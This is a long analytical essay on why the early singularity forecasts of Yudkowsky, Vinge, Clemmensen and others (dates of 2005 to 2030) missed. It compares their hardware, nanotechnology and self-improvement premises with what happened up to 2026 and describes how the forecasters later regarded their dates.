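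An industry would supply more programmers and the money to pay them. Yudkowsky thought earlier companies had gone wrong by promising to replace human experts. He proposed instead to sell AI as a tool for finding bugs and cutting the cost of writing software. He wrote that information technology made up half of all US capital spending, so even a modest saving would be worth a lot. Companies that adopted the tools would have a reason to improve them, and because the tools worked on code, each improvement would be a step towards an AI that could rewrite its own code.

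When Yudkowsky announced the plan, he divided the technical work into fourteen stages, from a new programming language called Flare, through a compiler that could optimise itself, to "Transcendence". If the stages ran one after another, the project had to complete one every eight or nine months to finish in 2010, or about every four months to finish in 2005. He expected some of the early stages to overlap. He had no finished design for Flare, and he described the first version of the AI as "simply an idea" that would take him at least a month to turn into a design. He had worked out the sequence by starting with a seed AI and asking what would have to come before it, which gave the order of the stages but not how long each would take.

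The comparison with the web is weakest for the design of the central architecture, where speed mattered most to the plan. Once that architecture existed, volunteers and companies could write modules for particular subjects, such as accounting or chess. But Yudkowsky thought that designing it would take more genius than any earlier breakthrough in history, and that a team could not turn his outline into a working design without a specialist. An industry would therefore have sped up work on the modules, which was already easy to share, while the architecture would still have depended on a few people.

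Yudkowsky's evidence that a few people might be enough was Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which applied general rules of thumb to models of particular subjects and could revise those rules. He credited it with "promising" results in areas from game-playing to computer chip design, by which he meant that it had done at least one thing no human had done. He thought that other successful AI research had captured single aspects of thought, such as vision or analogy, and that only Lenat had tried to build a whole mind. He found this comforting because it meant there was "no long history of failure to contend with".

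This answers the objection that AI researchers had been failing for forty years, but it leaves Eurisko as the only example. If none of the other projects count as attempts to build a mind, their failures are not evidence of how hard the task is, and Eurisko's results are almost no help in estimating how long the rest of it would take. Nearly twenty years had also passed since Lenat wrote Eurisko. Either nobody had tried to take the program further, as Yudkowsky supposed, or people had tried and got stuck. He could not run it to check, because the source code was not available. His own first version was meant to match Eurisko or do somewhat better, which would have put the project about where Lenat had been two decades before.

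The budget was small for a project with such a close deadline. Yudkowsky estimated that he needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, with two programmers. He said that two programmers were unlikely to bring about the singularity. He hoped the Institute would later employ a couple of dozen people, but doubted that even this would be enough to finish by 2005 or 2010.

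### A new plan with the same date

Yudkowsky abandoned most of this approach within sixteen months. In a note in the version of the plan last modified in April 2001, he described much of it as obsolete since the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000. He wrote that the Institute did not intend to use open-source development, that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought.

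He had no reason to change the target, because he had derived it from the expected arrival of nanotechnology, which did not depend on how anyone built the AI. But the change of plan should have affected his view of whether the project could meet it. In January 2000 he had written that a private effort would probably be too slow and that the necessary speed would "take an industry", yet he now proposed a private effort. His new design ideas had to save at least as much time as the volunteers and companies would have, and he had not yet tested them with a working AI.

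The Institute nevertheless began to give the target years as its forecast. In about 2001 it published a "best guess" that its final-stage AI would become superhuman between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It added that, as always with basic research, this was only a guess, and that the timing depended heavily on funding. The year 2010, which the plan had set as a deadline and explicitly not as the most likely date, was now one of the two most likely dates.

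Yudkowsky still sometimes distinguished between a projection and a target. At some point after he founded the Institute, he wrote that he did not "project" when the singularity would occur but had a "target date". He wanted it to happen in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance if someone gave him $100 million a year. He said the Institute would like to finish in 2008 or so. The $100 million was about a thousand times the yearly budget in his original plan, so 2005 was hardly a realistic date for the organisation he had.

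### January 2001: four reasons for 2008

The clearest record of the change is a post to the Extropians mailing list on 17 January 2001. Jim Fehlinger, a subscriber, had noticed that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity kept getting earlier. He remembered it as 2035, when he would be 83, and then 2025. Now it was 2008, before he would have paid off his mortgage. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) told him not to count on avoiding the mortgage payments, since the range still extended to 2020, but called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

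He gave four reasons. The most important was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power after a long research programme. The second reason was that he had lowered his estimate of the computing power required. The third was that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science, commercial AI and public interest in the singularity, though to a lesser extent. The fourth was that he had started asking a different question.

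Yudkowsky's computing argument rests on the slowness of neurons, which work at about 200 cycles per second, while the computers of 2001 ran at hundreds of millions. He reasoned that the brain uses its many cells largely to do in one slow step what a fast machine could do in a sequence of simple steps. A spreadsheet would also need a massively parallel computer if each processor ran at 200 cycles per second. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude", a factor of 1,000 or 10,000.

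This is a reasonable argument for some reduction, because a brain that has no time to work through a calculation in order may have to explore many possibilities at once and discard most of them. But the size of the reduction depends on how much of thinking works step by step like a spreadsheet. Recognising a face involves many operations that can run side by side, and a fast processor still has to do them all. Yudkowsky did not explain in the post how he arrived at the factor.

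The reduction changes the date a lot. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) had estimated the brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second. In the version he updated in 2000, he put a home computer at one hundred-millionth of this, or 10⁹, and said that IBM planned a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would reach 10¹⁵ by 2005. He gave the doubling time as two years. The table uses these figures and assumes that a cluster of 1,000 home computers is 1,000 times as powerful as one.

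| Machine | Matches the brain at 10¹⁷ | After a thousandfold cut | After a ten-thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home computer | 2053 | 2033 | 2027 |
| Cluster of 1,000 | 2033 | 2013 | 2007 |
| Blue Gene and its successors | 2018 | By 2005 | By 2005 |

With the old estimate, the best supercomputers would match a brain in 2018, close to his CRNS date of 2020 for AI. With the new estimate, a large cluster would match a brain between 2007 and 2013, which fits his new date of 2008. A cluster of 100 machines would reach that point six to seven years later.

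At one doubling every two years, the same cut also brings a forecast forward by 20 to 27 years. This moves his older date of 2035 to between 2008 and 2015, the same range he later remembered as his "real guess" in this period. He did not describe making this calculation, though, and he had already reached 2008 in 1997 by extrapolating other people's forecasts.

Yudkowsky's fourth reason was a change in the question he was asking, rather than evidence about technology. He said he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension, and had started asking when he needed to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity. He would not turn 65 until 2044, so he could dismiss the pension by naming an earlier date by which the singularity would almost certainly have happened. To decide how quickly to act, he needed the earliest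 date at which it might plausibly happen. Someone could give 2035 as the first date and 2008 as the second without changing their probabilities.

Part of the 27-year shift that Fehlinger noticed may have been a move from the late end of the range to the early end. Planning for an early date is sensible when being late is disastrous, but it is a mistake to treat that cautious date as the expected one. Yudkowsky did this when he called 2025 far beyond the "expected" singularity, although his first three reasons may have convinced him that the expected date had also moved.

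### Nine-tenths of the probability

On 15 October 2001, Yudkowsky wrote on the list that his probability curve peaked at 2008 to 2010. Leitl joked the next day that forecasters who chose 2040 or 2050 could avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home or a "dewar", the flask in which cryonics companies store frozen bodies. Yudkowsky took the point seriously. He thought that people who could not bear public embarrassment ended up planning for 2040, "when 2005-2020 covers nine-tenths of the probability spectrum". He would extend the range only to 2025, even if there were no organised drive for the singularity.

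He called a singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, unless it was delayed by a nuclear war or a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He thought regulation, inequality and trouble in the capital markets would not be enough to delay it that long. "If it happens in 2050, it doesn't happen," he wrote, adding that he was publicly opening himself to being proved wrong.

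Fear of embarrassment may well lead some forecasters to choose later dates, and Yudkowsky mentioned in the same post that looking foolish could make it harder for him to gather support. But he also had a motive to choose earlier dates, because he was running an organisation that needed donors and its work looked more urgent if the singularity was near. Neither motive is evidence about when the technology would arrive.

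His dismissal of 2050 follows from the range, provided he was right to give the range nine-tenths of the probability. To see how much depends on this, suppose that 2005 to 2020 leaves equal chances on either side, and that a wait twice as long as the middle estimate is as likely as one half as long. The middle estimate then falls in 2009. The chance of a date in 2050 or later rises quickly if the range deserves less confidence:

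| Probability given to 2005–2020 | Chance of 2050 or later |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1 in 2,300 |
| 70% | About 1 in 56 |
| 50% | About 1 in 12 |

Planners might safely ignore a risk of one in 2,300, but not a risk of one in 12. Yudkowsky's certainty about 2050 was therefore justified only if he was right about both the technology and the reliability of his own range.

He later explained that he had arrived at 2005 to 2020 by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until it did not seem very likely that the singularity would fall outside them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown in 1974 that people who start from one figure and adjust it usually stop too soon, so ranges made this way tend to be too narrow. The method also keeps any mistake in the original guess, because the wider range is built around it.

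Uncertainty about hardware alone would have been enough to produce the whole range of dates. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 180 in fifteen years. Yudkowsky had just changed his own estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so he had reason to suspect that it might need another correction, in either direction. He could reply that hardware was not the main obstacle, as he had argued since 1998. In that case the date depended on software, for which he had Eurisko and some designs that nobody had built yet.

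His range had also become much narrower. His June 1999 forecast for the end of life as people knew it implies a nearly 40 per cent chance of a date after 2020, if the two-thirds probability he gave to the period from 2010 to 2025 is spread evenly over those years. By October 2001 that chance had fallen to about 5 per cent, though the two forecasts are not exactly comparable, because the earlier one covered the destruction of the world as well as the singularity. The main changes in the 28 months between them were some new ideas and encouraging news about nanotechnology.

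One argument for an early upper limit is stronger than any in the October post. If nanotechnology arrived in about 2010, either the world would survive and computers built with it would make AI much easier to build, or the world would not survive and there would be no later singularity. Few of the possible singularities would therefore come after 2020. Vinge attached a similar condition in 2010, when he called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. But this argument makes the 2020 limit depend on when nanotechnology arrives, so a delay in nanotechnology would also delay the limit. Yudkowsky's only stated exceptions were war and revolt, so he did not allow for nanotechnology taking longer.

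The October 2001 forecast also fits badly with the plan. In January 2000 he had wanted singularitarians to bring AI forward from 2020 to 2010 or 2005. In the later forecast, the lack of an organised drive changed only the late end of the range, from 2020 to 2025. With the same kind of curve as before, the middle estimate shifts by just one year, from 2009 to 2010. If so, the singularitarian movement made little difference to the date, and AI would probably arrive by the old deadline even if nobody organised to meet it.

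In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide to the movement's views, Worley wrote that other singularitarians' predictions all fell between the time of writing and about 2030. The earliest predictions of a "hard take off", a very rapid jump to superintelligence, were for 2005 to 2010. Most agreed that if nothing had happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it. Worley also thought that by 2040 at the latest, people could find a suitable AI by having computers generate and test programs automatically. The 2030 limit he gave for most predictions was ten years later than Yudkowsky's and the same as the one Vinge had set in 1993.

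Readers had trouble keeping track of Yudkowsky's claims. In January 2002 Smigrodzki referred on the list to the singularity "as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky replied that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who predicted this. Smigrodzki said he had thought the prediction was Yudkowsky's, and cited a range of 2008 to 2025 from the archives. The post of 17 January contains both years, but in it Yudkowsky ended the range at 2020 and mentioned 2025 only to dismiss it. Smigrodzki had therefore misread the forecast, unless he had found a different message.

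## Which premises held when the dates passed

No superintelligence arrived by 2005, 2006, 2008, 2010 or 2021. The forecasts rested on different arguments, and some of their premises were right. Computers reached about the speeds Moravec and Yudkowsky expected, sometimes earlier than they expected. But the software was missing at each date, and nanotechnology never arrived to make up for it.

| Date | What it relied on | What happened |
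|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A single breakthrough (Yudkowsky, 1998); also the preferred target of the 2000 plan | No such breakthrough; the Singularity Institute had no seed AI |
| 2006 | Software joining people and the web into a superhuman partnership (Clemmensen) | Nobody wrote the software |
| 2008 | Forecasts moving a year earlier every year (1997); a seed AI running on a cluster of ordinary computers (2001) | Forecasts stayed near 2030; the clusters existed but the AI did not |
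| 2010 | A deadline set by the expected arrival of nanotechnology | Neither nanotechnology nor a seed AI arrived |
| 2021 | Computers matching the brain, after which AIs take over the research | Computers matched the estimates, but AIs could not take over |

Anyone could have checked the 1997 argument for 2008 before that year. If forecasts had kept moving a year earlier every year, forecasters in 2006 would have been naming 2009. In October 2006, *How's that Singularity coming along?* (Jed, 2006) compared Vinge's essay with Kurzweil's recent book, which put human-level AI at 2029. Vinge's latest date had been 2030, so the forecast had hardly moved in thirteen years. Jed found no particular flaw in Kurzweil's argument but distrusted it because enthusiasts had been saying for decades that strong AI was imminent.

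### Computers as fast as the brain estimates

Both of Moravec's hardware forecasts were too cautious. In 1988 he estimated that a humanlike computer would need to do 10 trillion calculations per second, and he expected a machine that fast to cost about $10 million by 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 for about $5 million, by linking 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a cluster called System X. Moravec expected the same power in a $1,000 computer by 2030, but in November 2020 Microsoft began selling a $499 games console that could do 12 trillion calculations per second.

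System X was also close to the hardware Yudkowsky had in mind in January 2001, when he planned to build his AI on a cluster of ordinary machines and lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the low end of that range, he could have had the hardware in 2003, five years before 2008.

The next table compares the speed of the fastest computer at each date with three of the estimates for the brain. The computer speeds come from the standard ranking of supercomputers, which measures how fast they solve large systems of equations.

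| Year | Fastest computer | Calculations per second | Multiple of 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | Multiple of 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | Multiple of 10¹⁷ (Yudkowsky, 1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Blue Gene/L | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 28 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 110 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 260 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 2021 | Fugaku | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 44,000 | 44 | 4.4 |

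Blue Gene fell short of the 10¹⁵ that Yudkowsky had expected from it by 2005, but the supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018, the year his older estimate implied. By 2021 the fastest computer exceeded all three estimates.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay about Moravec that the world had already passed Moravec's threshold and there was still no human-level AI. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that by 1998 Moravec was treating computing power as a prerequisite, so serious research could begin only once researchers had the machines. That is a reasonable explanation of why AI might lag behind hardware, but the 2021 calculation included no such lag.

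### How far Finney was right

In October 1997 Finney predicted a "big wall" in computer technology within ten years, because the voltage in a silicon chip could not keep falling as the parts shrank. Chip makers hit such a wall in about 2004. A processor's heat output rises with its clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, and with the square of its voltage. Engineers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip while the voltage was falling, but not after it levelled off at around one volt.

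Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 0.3 gigahertz in 1997 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a doubling about every two years. At that rate, chips would have reached roughly 1,000 gigahertz by 2021, but they reached only about 5. Finney had worried about the electric field across each component, and heat turned out to be the tighter limit, but he had identified the right cause and decade.

Finney was wrong to doubt that computing power per dollar would double five times in ten years, a 32-fold gain. The fastest computer of 1997, ASCI Red, did about one trillion calculations per second and cost around $50 million. Six years later, System X delivered roughly ninety times as much computing power per dollar. Chip makers kept fitting more transistors on each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. *Singularity Objections*, a list from the later singularitarian mailing list SL4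 that replied to critics, noted that transistor counts had stayed on trend into 2007 and 2008.

Yudkowsky's flippant list of successors to shrinking silicon correctly included parallel processing, along with several technologies that did nothing for ordinary computers in that period, such as quantum transistors and diamond disk drives. He gave the matter more thought in the 2000 plan, where he wanted his programming language to run well on many processors at once, partly to keep the industry going if Moore's law temporarily failed. He also looked forward to a home computer with sixteen processors, and such machines were on sale by the late 2010s.

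He also asked why nobody put a thousand simple processors on one chip, and concluded that programmers had no techniques for using them. He expected that an AI able to rewrite programs would solve this problem. Video games provided a solution first, because drawing a picture splits easily into thousands of small calculations. By 2012 some graphics chips had more than a thousand simple processors, and researchers were already using them to train neural networks.

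The change affects the series behind the 2021 date, in which AIs think twice as fast each time they move to new computers. A computer with twice as many processors can run twice as many AIs, but it speeds up one AI's thinking only if the work divides into parts that can run at the same time. After 2004, each doubling of computing power would have added AI researchers as much as it sped them up, and extra researchers help less than extra speed.

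### What became of the assembler

These forecasts relied on nanotechnology more than on any other technology. It was expected to provide almost unlimited hardware, let an AI build new machines within hours, and cause the war that made 2010 a deadline. Nobody had built a self-copying assembler by 2010, and nobody has as of December 2026.

Zyvex had expected a molecular assembler between 2003 and 2008. By 2008 it was selling materials strengthened with carbon nanotubes, and instruments for handling tiny samples under electron microscopes. The US government had begun spending heavily on nanotechnology in 2001, but most of the money went to materials, chemistry and electronics. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued publicly that the assemblers Drexler proposed could not work because the "fingers" handling each atom would be too big and too sticky.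 Drexler rejected the argument, and no experiment settled the dispute.

Laboratories did make simpler molecular machines. In 2010 a group at New York University built an assembly line out of DNA, on which a molecular "walker" collected gold particles from up to three stations. In 2013 chemists at Manchester described a molecule that joined three amino acids in a set order, taking about half a day for each. Neither machine could copy itself, and both relied on chemists to make their parts.

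Yudkowsky's curve was badly wrong about nanotechnology, which it gave about a 97 per cent chance of arriving by 2020. Luckily, nanotechnology did not arrive, and his 2010 deadline for a seed AI passed without consequence. By his own reasoning, missing that deadline would have been catastrophic if nanotechnology had arrived on his schedule and led to war.

Without assemblers, an AI that designs a better chip has to wait for ordinary factories to make it. A new factory for advanced chips takes about three years to build, and each batch of chips then takes around three months to make. The fraction of each doubling that faster thinking cannot shorten is therefore well above zero, so the series of doublings no longer converges on an end date.

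### One design or a great deal of training

In the 2000 plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of brilliant and original design, rather than "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought earlier researchers had believed such things because their computers were so weak that they needed theories promising success on them.

The AI of the 2020s is much closer to the idea he rejected. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. They train it to predict the next word in a large share of the text on the internet. After each prediction, the computer adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next one better. Further training rewards the network for useful answers and completed tasks. Programmers write the training procedure but not most of the abilities it produces.

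Small teams did supply important ideas. Three researchers in Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over much of the field in 2012, and trained it on two gaming graphics cards. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the transformer, the design behind most later language models. But neither idea led to runaway improvement. Companies got most of the benefit by spending far more to train far larger networks.

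Training also explains why hardware that was adequate by 1996 standards fell short in practice. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. At Moravec's 10¹³ calculations per second, a brain would need about a thousand years to do that many. Running at full speed, the fastest computer of 2005 would have needed about 35 years, the fastest of 2008 about nine years, and the fastest of 2010 about four years. The fastest computer of 2021 would have needed about eight days. Better methods would shorten these times, but GPT-3 was also nowhere near a superintelligence.

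"Human equivalence" measures the computing power needed to run an existing mind. Yudkowsky could ignore the computing power needed to produce one because he meant to design it by hand. For anyone who has to train a mind, the computing power needed for training is what matters, and even someone who had known the training method in 2005 would not have had enough to use it by 2008.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the progress to credit to hardware. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, the AI researcher Carl Shulman argued that hardware deserved the larger share, since computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human effort on AI by only a few. Kosoy objected that extra computing power would not have turned ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, reconciled the two views by suggesting that every method has a range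 within which more computing power helps, and that new methods are valuable mainly because they widen that range.

In Christiano's chess example, modern programs could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, and the old programs running on modern hardware could have won it on far less than a thousandth. But playing at the level of 2015 requires modern programs, because the old ones hardly improve however much hardware they get. On this account, a breakthrough and a hardware trend are poor substitutes for each other, which counts against both the dates that assumed an insight would be enough and the date that assumed fast computers would be.

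Companies now buy AI as a programming tool, as Yudkowsky had proposed. In the twelfth of his plan's fourteen stages, most programming would consist of telling an AI in ordinary language what you want, which now describes a good deal of commercial programming. He placed this stage shortly before the singularity, though he said the stage might not happen and was not necessary.

### AI doing AI research

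Good's argument and the series both imply that progress will speed up once machines do the research. By 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at the leading companies for outsiders to start checking this prediction.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of the company's models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that humans remained involved even though AI was taking over some components. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75 per cent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes.

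So AI's share of the coding more than doubled in five months without an obvious effect on the pace. Some of the effect may come later, since code written in September helps to build models that appear months afterwards. But the gain could stay small, because people still have to choose the experiments, wait for the computers to run them and check the results. If writing code takes a quarter of a research project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project goes only a third faster.

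The same thing seems to happen outside the AI companies. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which AI agents greatly increased how much code developers wrote but not how much software the firms released.

Google released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks, between 13 October and 18 November. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI systems were helping researchers design networks, tune settings, produce training data and find faults in the next model. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process could run by itself.

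His statement is compatible with the October report. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Kitchen made this point about chip design in 1996, when better tools and more designers were producing the same steady doublings. The pace may also have picked up after September, but four releases in five weeks do not show that, because a company can release several versions of one model in quick succession.

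Executives also have a financial reason to stress self-improvement. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenues do not sustain the spending. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it gives figures for how much of the work AI did, although the lab compiled them itself.

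*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration were coming, while others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Whichever view is right, the premise behind the 2021 date did not hold. The series required AIs that could replace human researchers by 2017, or by 2021 on the later reading, and AIs had not replaced them even by 2026.

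### After the money arrived

In 1997 Yudkowsky gave odds of 2 to 1 that the singularity or the destruction of the world would come within two years of "Big Money" pouring into singularity development. The money has since come. The News International puts Alphabet's planned infrastructure spending for 2026 at nearly $205 billion. That is about six times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which was about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

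The 2000 plan quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler, the role he wanted for himself, would be enough. The AI industry has since spent many times the cost of 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

Whether the odds failed depends on when the two years began, which Yudkowsky's wording does not make clear. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and a reported $10 billion in January 2023. The table assumes the odds imply the same chance in every month.

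| Start of "Big Money" | Two years end | Chance of no singularity or "worlddeath" by December 2026, on his odds |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | July 2021 | 2% |
| January 2023 | January 2025 | 12% |
| January 2026 | January 2028 | 60% |

January 2023 is the more natural start, and counting from then, the odds were much too high. $10 billion was big money by any standard of 1997, when Yudkowsky's own projects had almost none, and OpenAI had said since 2015 that it aimed to build machines with general intelligence. A defender could choose the last row instead and argue that earlier investors were paying for chatbots rather than a singularity. Sekhon's remarks partly support this, since he describes self-improvement as only now becoming central to the investment.

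### Where AI stood in December 2026

As of December 2026, no AI model is a superintelligence, though the best ones exceed most people in many fields. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. They are also improving fast. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model of that name scored 53 on an index combining many tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's previous model of the same class, about seven months older, scored 30.

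The old argument about dates continues. In April John Clark wrote to ExI Chat, the successor to the Extropians list, and to two other groups that the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their date for the singularity from late 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 (thread beginning with Clark 2026, *Human extinction outlook*). In the same thread, Russell Standish wrote that he thought artificial general intelligence already existed, but he bet that the singularity was at least one decade away, if not two. He doubted that AIs would be running chip companies such as Intel and TSMC within two to four years. Clark replied that AIs were already building their successors, and that such feedback makes any milestone hard to date.

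These forecasts give a rough idea of how large the early errors may be. The table shows the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, counting the 2021 date from 1996.

| If the singularity comes in | 2021, forecast in 1996 | 2008, forecast in 1997 | 2006, forecast in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 2030 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2036 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2046 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

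If it never comes, of course, no ratio applies. Vinge's window stays open until the end of 2030.

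## How the authors later regarded their dates

Yudkowsky withdrew his date and tried the same method again with new numbers. He eventually decided that the method could never have given a reliable date, and he also stopped wanting superintelligence to come early. Clemmensen was still defending his date in his last known message about it, and Vinge kept to his window in every interview he gave on the subject up to 2011.

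### Clemmensen's last comments on 2006

Clemmensen rejoined the Extropians list in July 2001 and wrote that he still expected the singularity no later than 2006, the date he had announced in 1996. He added that he had told Damien, another member, to disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead, which would include his own.

He may not have been entirely serious. In the same message he reported that the cable company had reached his street, four years after first promising to, and joked that the inertia of cable and telephone companies was the only force on the planet that could delay the singularity. This inertia was a real weakness in his forecast, because his 1996 paper had allowed a superhuman partnership at most three weeks to gain control of companies and have them build new machines.

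In January 2002 Clemmensen told the list to be very careful with his prediction because it was arbitrary. He still believed he was right, though, and gave a new reason. As far as he could tell, everyone else who had changed a prediction had moved it earlier, so the predictions were converging on his.

That was true of Yudkowsky, whose date had moved from 2035 to 2008 in a few years, but not of Moravec, who had moved his dates later between the 1970s and the mid-1980s. The reasoning also resembles Yudkowsky's 1997 extrapolation of other people's forecasts and has the same fault, because a shift in opinion is evidence only if new information caused it. In his latest known comment on the date, four years before it passed, Clemmensen concluded that 2006 was a guess but "not completely ridiculous".

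### Vinge keeps his window

Vinge's forecast window opened in 2005. In a 2006 interview, which Reason published the following year as *Superhuman Imagination*, he said he thought events were still on track. He joked that he would stand by his statement that the singularity would not come before 2005, a year that had already passed. He also repeated that the singularity might never happen.

Vinge listed three things that could prevent superintelligence, in order of likelihood. The first was physical disaster, above all a nuclear war between states. The second was that people might never work out how to "connect the parts", however powerful the hardware became. He thought most thoughtful scepticism rested on this possibility. The third was that the brain might compute far more than Moravec had estimated.

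In 1998 he had ranked a permanent failure to master large software as the second most likely outcome, but he later seems to have become somewhat more hopeful. He told *Reason* that computers were becoming comparable in power to the brains of some animals, which was at least a reason for optimism, though he expected that a great deal of human genius would still be needed.

He also used Moravec's estimate to explain why AI had disappointed. If the brain had much more computing power than the machines of the day, the failures were to be expected, and another decade or two of Moore's law could produce very interesting results before 2030. On this explanation, the earlier failures don't count against the forecast, but they could not have tested it either.

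In October 2009, at roughly the half-way point, an interviewer asked Vinge whether his forecast was still on track. He again said it was, but amended it to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war (McCauley 2009, *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*). The amendment gives him little room for excuses, because anyone can tell whether a nuclear war has happened. But it makes the forecast conditional on there being no catastrophe. Someone who gives a 20 per cent chance to a catastrophe, and a 90 per cent chance to a singularity by 2030 if there is none, gives the singularity only a 72 per cent chance overall.

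He told McCauley that there were four or five routes to the singularity and that the front runner changed from year to year. In 2009 he was most impressed by networks of small processors embedded in everyday objects. "Pure AI has been in eclipse," he said, but he thought the next decade's supercomputers might produce some surprises. The surprise came in 2012 with AlexNet, which its makers trained on two gaming graphics cards rather than a supercomputer.

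In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, Ottinger (2011) asked Vinge whether he still thought the singularity would happen within 20 to 30 years, which would have moved the date to between 2031 and 2041. Vinge answered that, barring catastrophes, he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030. Finney had complained in 1997 that the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, but Vinge kept his outer limit at 2030, which was 37 years off when he set it and 19 years off when he spoke to Ottinger.

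Vinge died in March 2024, almost seven years before the end of his forecast window. In *VALE*, a podcast episode in Vinge's memory, Pesce presents a 2019 conversation as one of Vinge's last interviews.

### Yudkowsky throws out his earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky at first kept his target date, even though he marked much of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete in an April 2001 note. That October, he still assigned 90% of the probability to the years from 2005 to 2020.

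Eliezer Yudkowsky later told readers of his website to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, whose opinions he did not share. In another version of the notice, he called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and described 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call".

The notice covers every date Yudkowsky gave between 1996 and 2001, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with any of them. A reader on LessWrong asked which ideas he now considered invalid and what had replaced them. The question mattered because he kept using some of the old arguments. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, later started a dispute over how much the disowned forecasts should still count.

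Yudkowsky gave a fuller explanation on the SL4 mailing list on 3 May 2006, when Bob Seidensticker asked what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believed. Yudkowsky thought popular futurism was beyond repair. He wrote that building an AI, though not easy, would be easier than getting people to stop predicting when one would arrive. He had learned of the research on heuristics and biases, the systematic errors people make when they judge probabilities, only in 2003, and then had to throw out all his earlier futurism and start again.

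He wrote more about the conjunction fallacy than about any other error. People commit it when they rate a detailed story as more probable than a simpler claim that the story includes. In one experiment he described, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year, 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The group asked about the invasion too gave a significantly higher figure, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely.

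Yudkowsky's main criticism of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was that it had far too many details to be true. "Someone will create AI" must be more probable than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain". He admitted the criticism was incomplete until he had shown that a specific detail was wrong, since a physics textbook is also very detailed.

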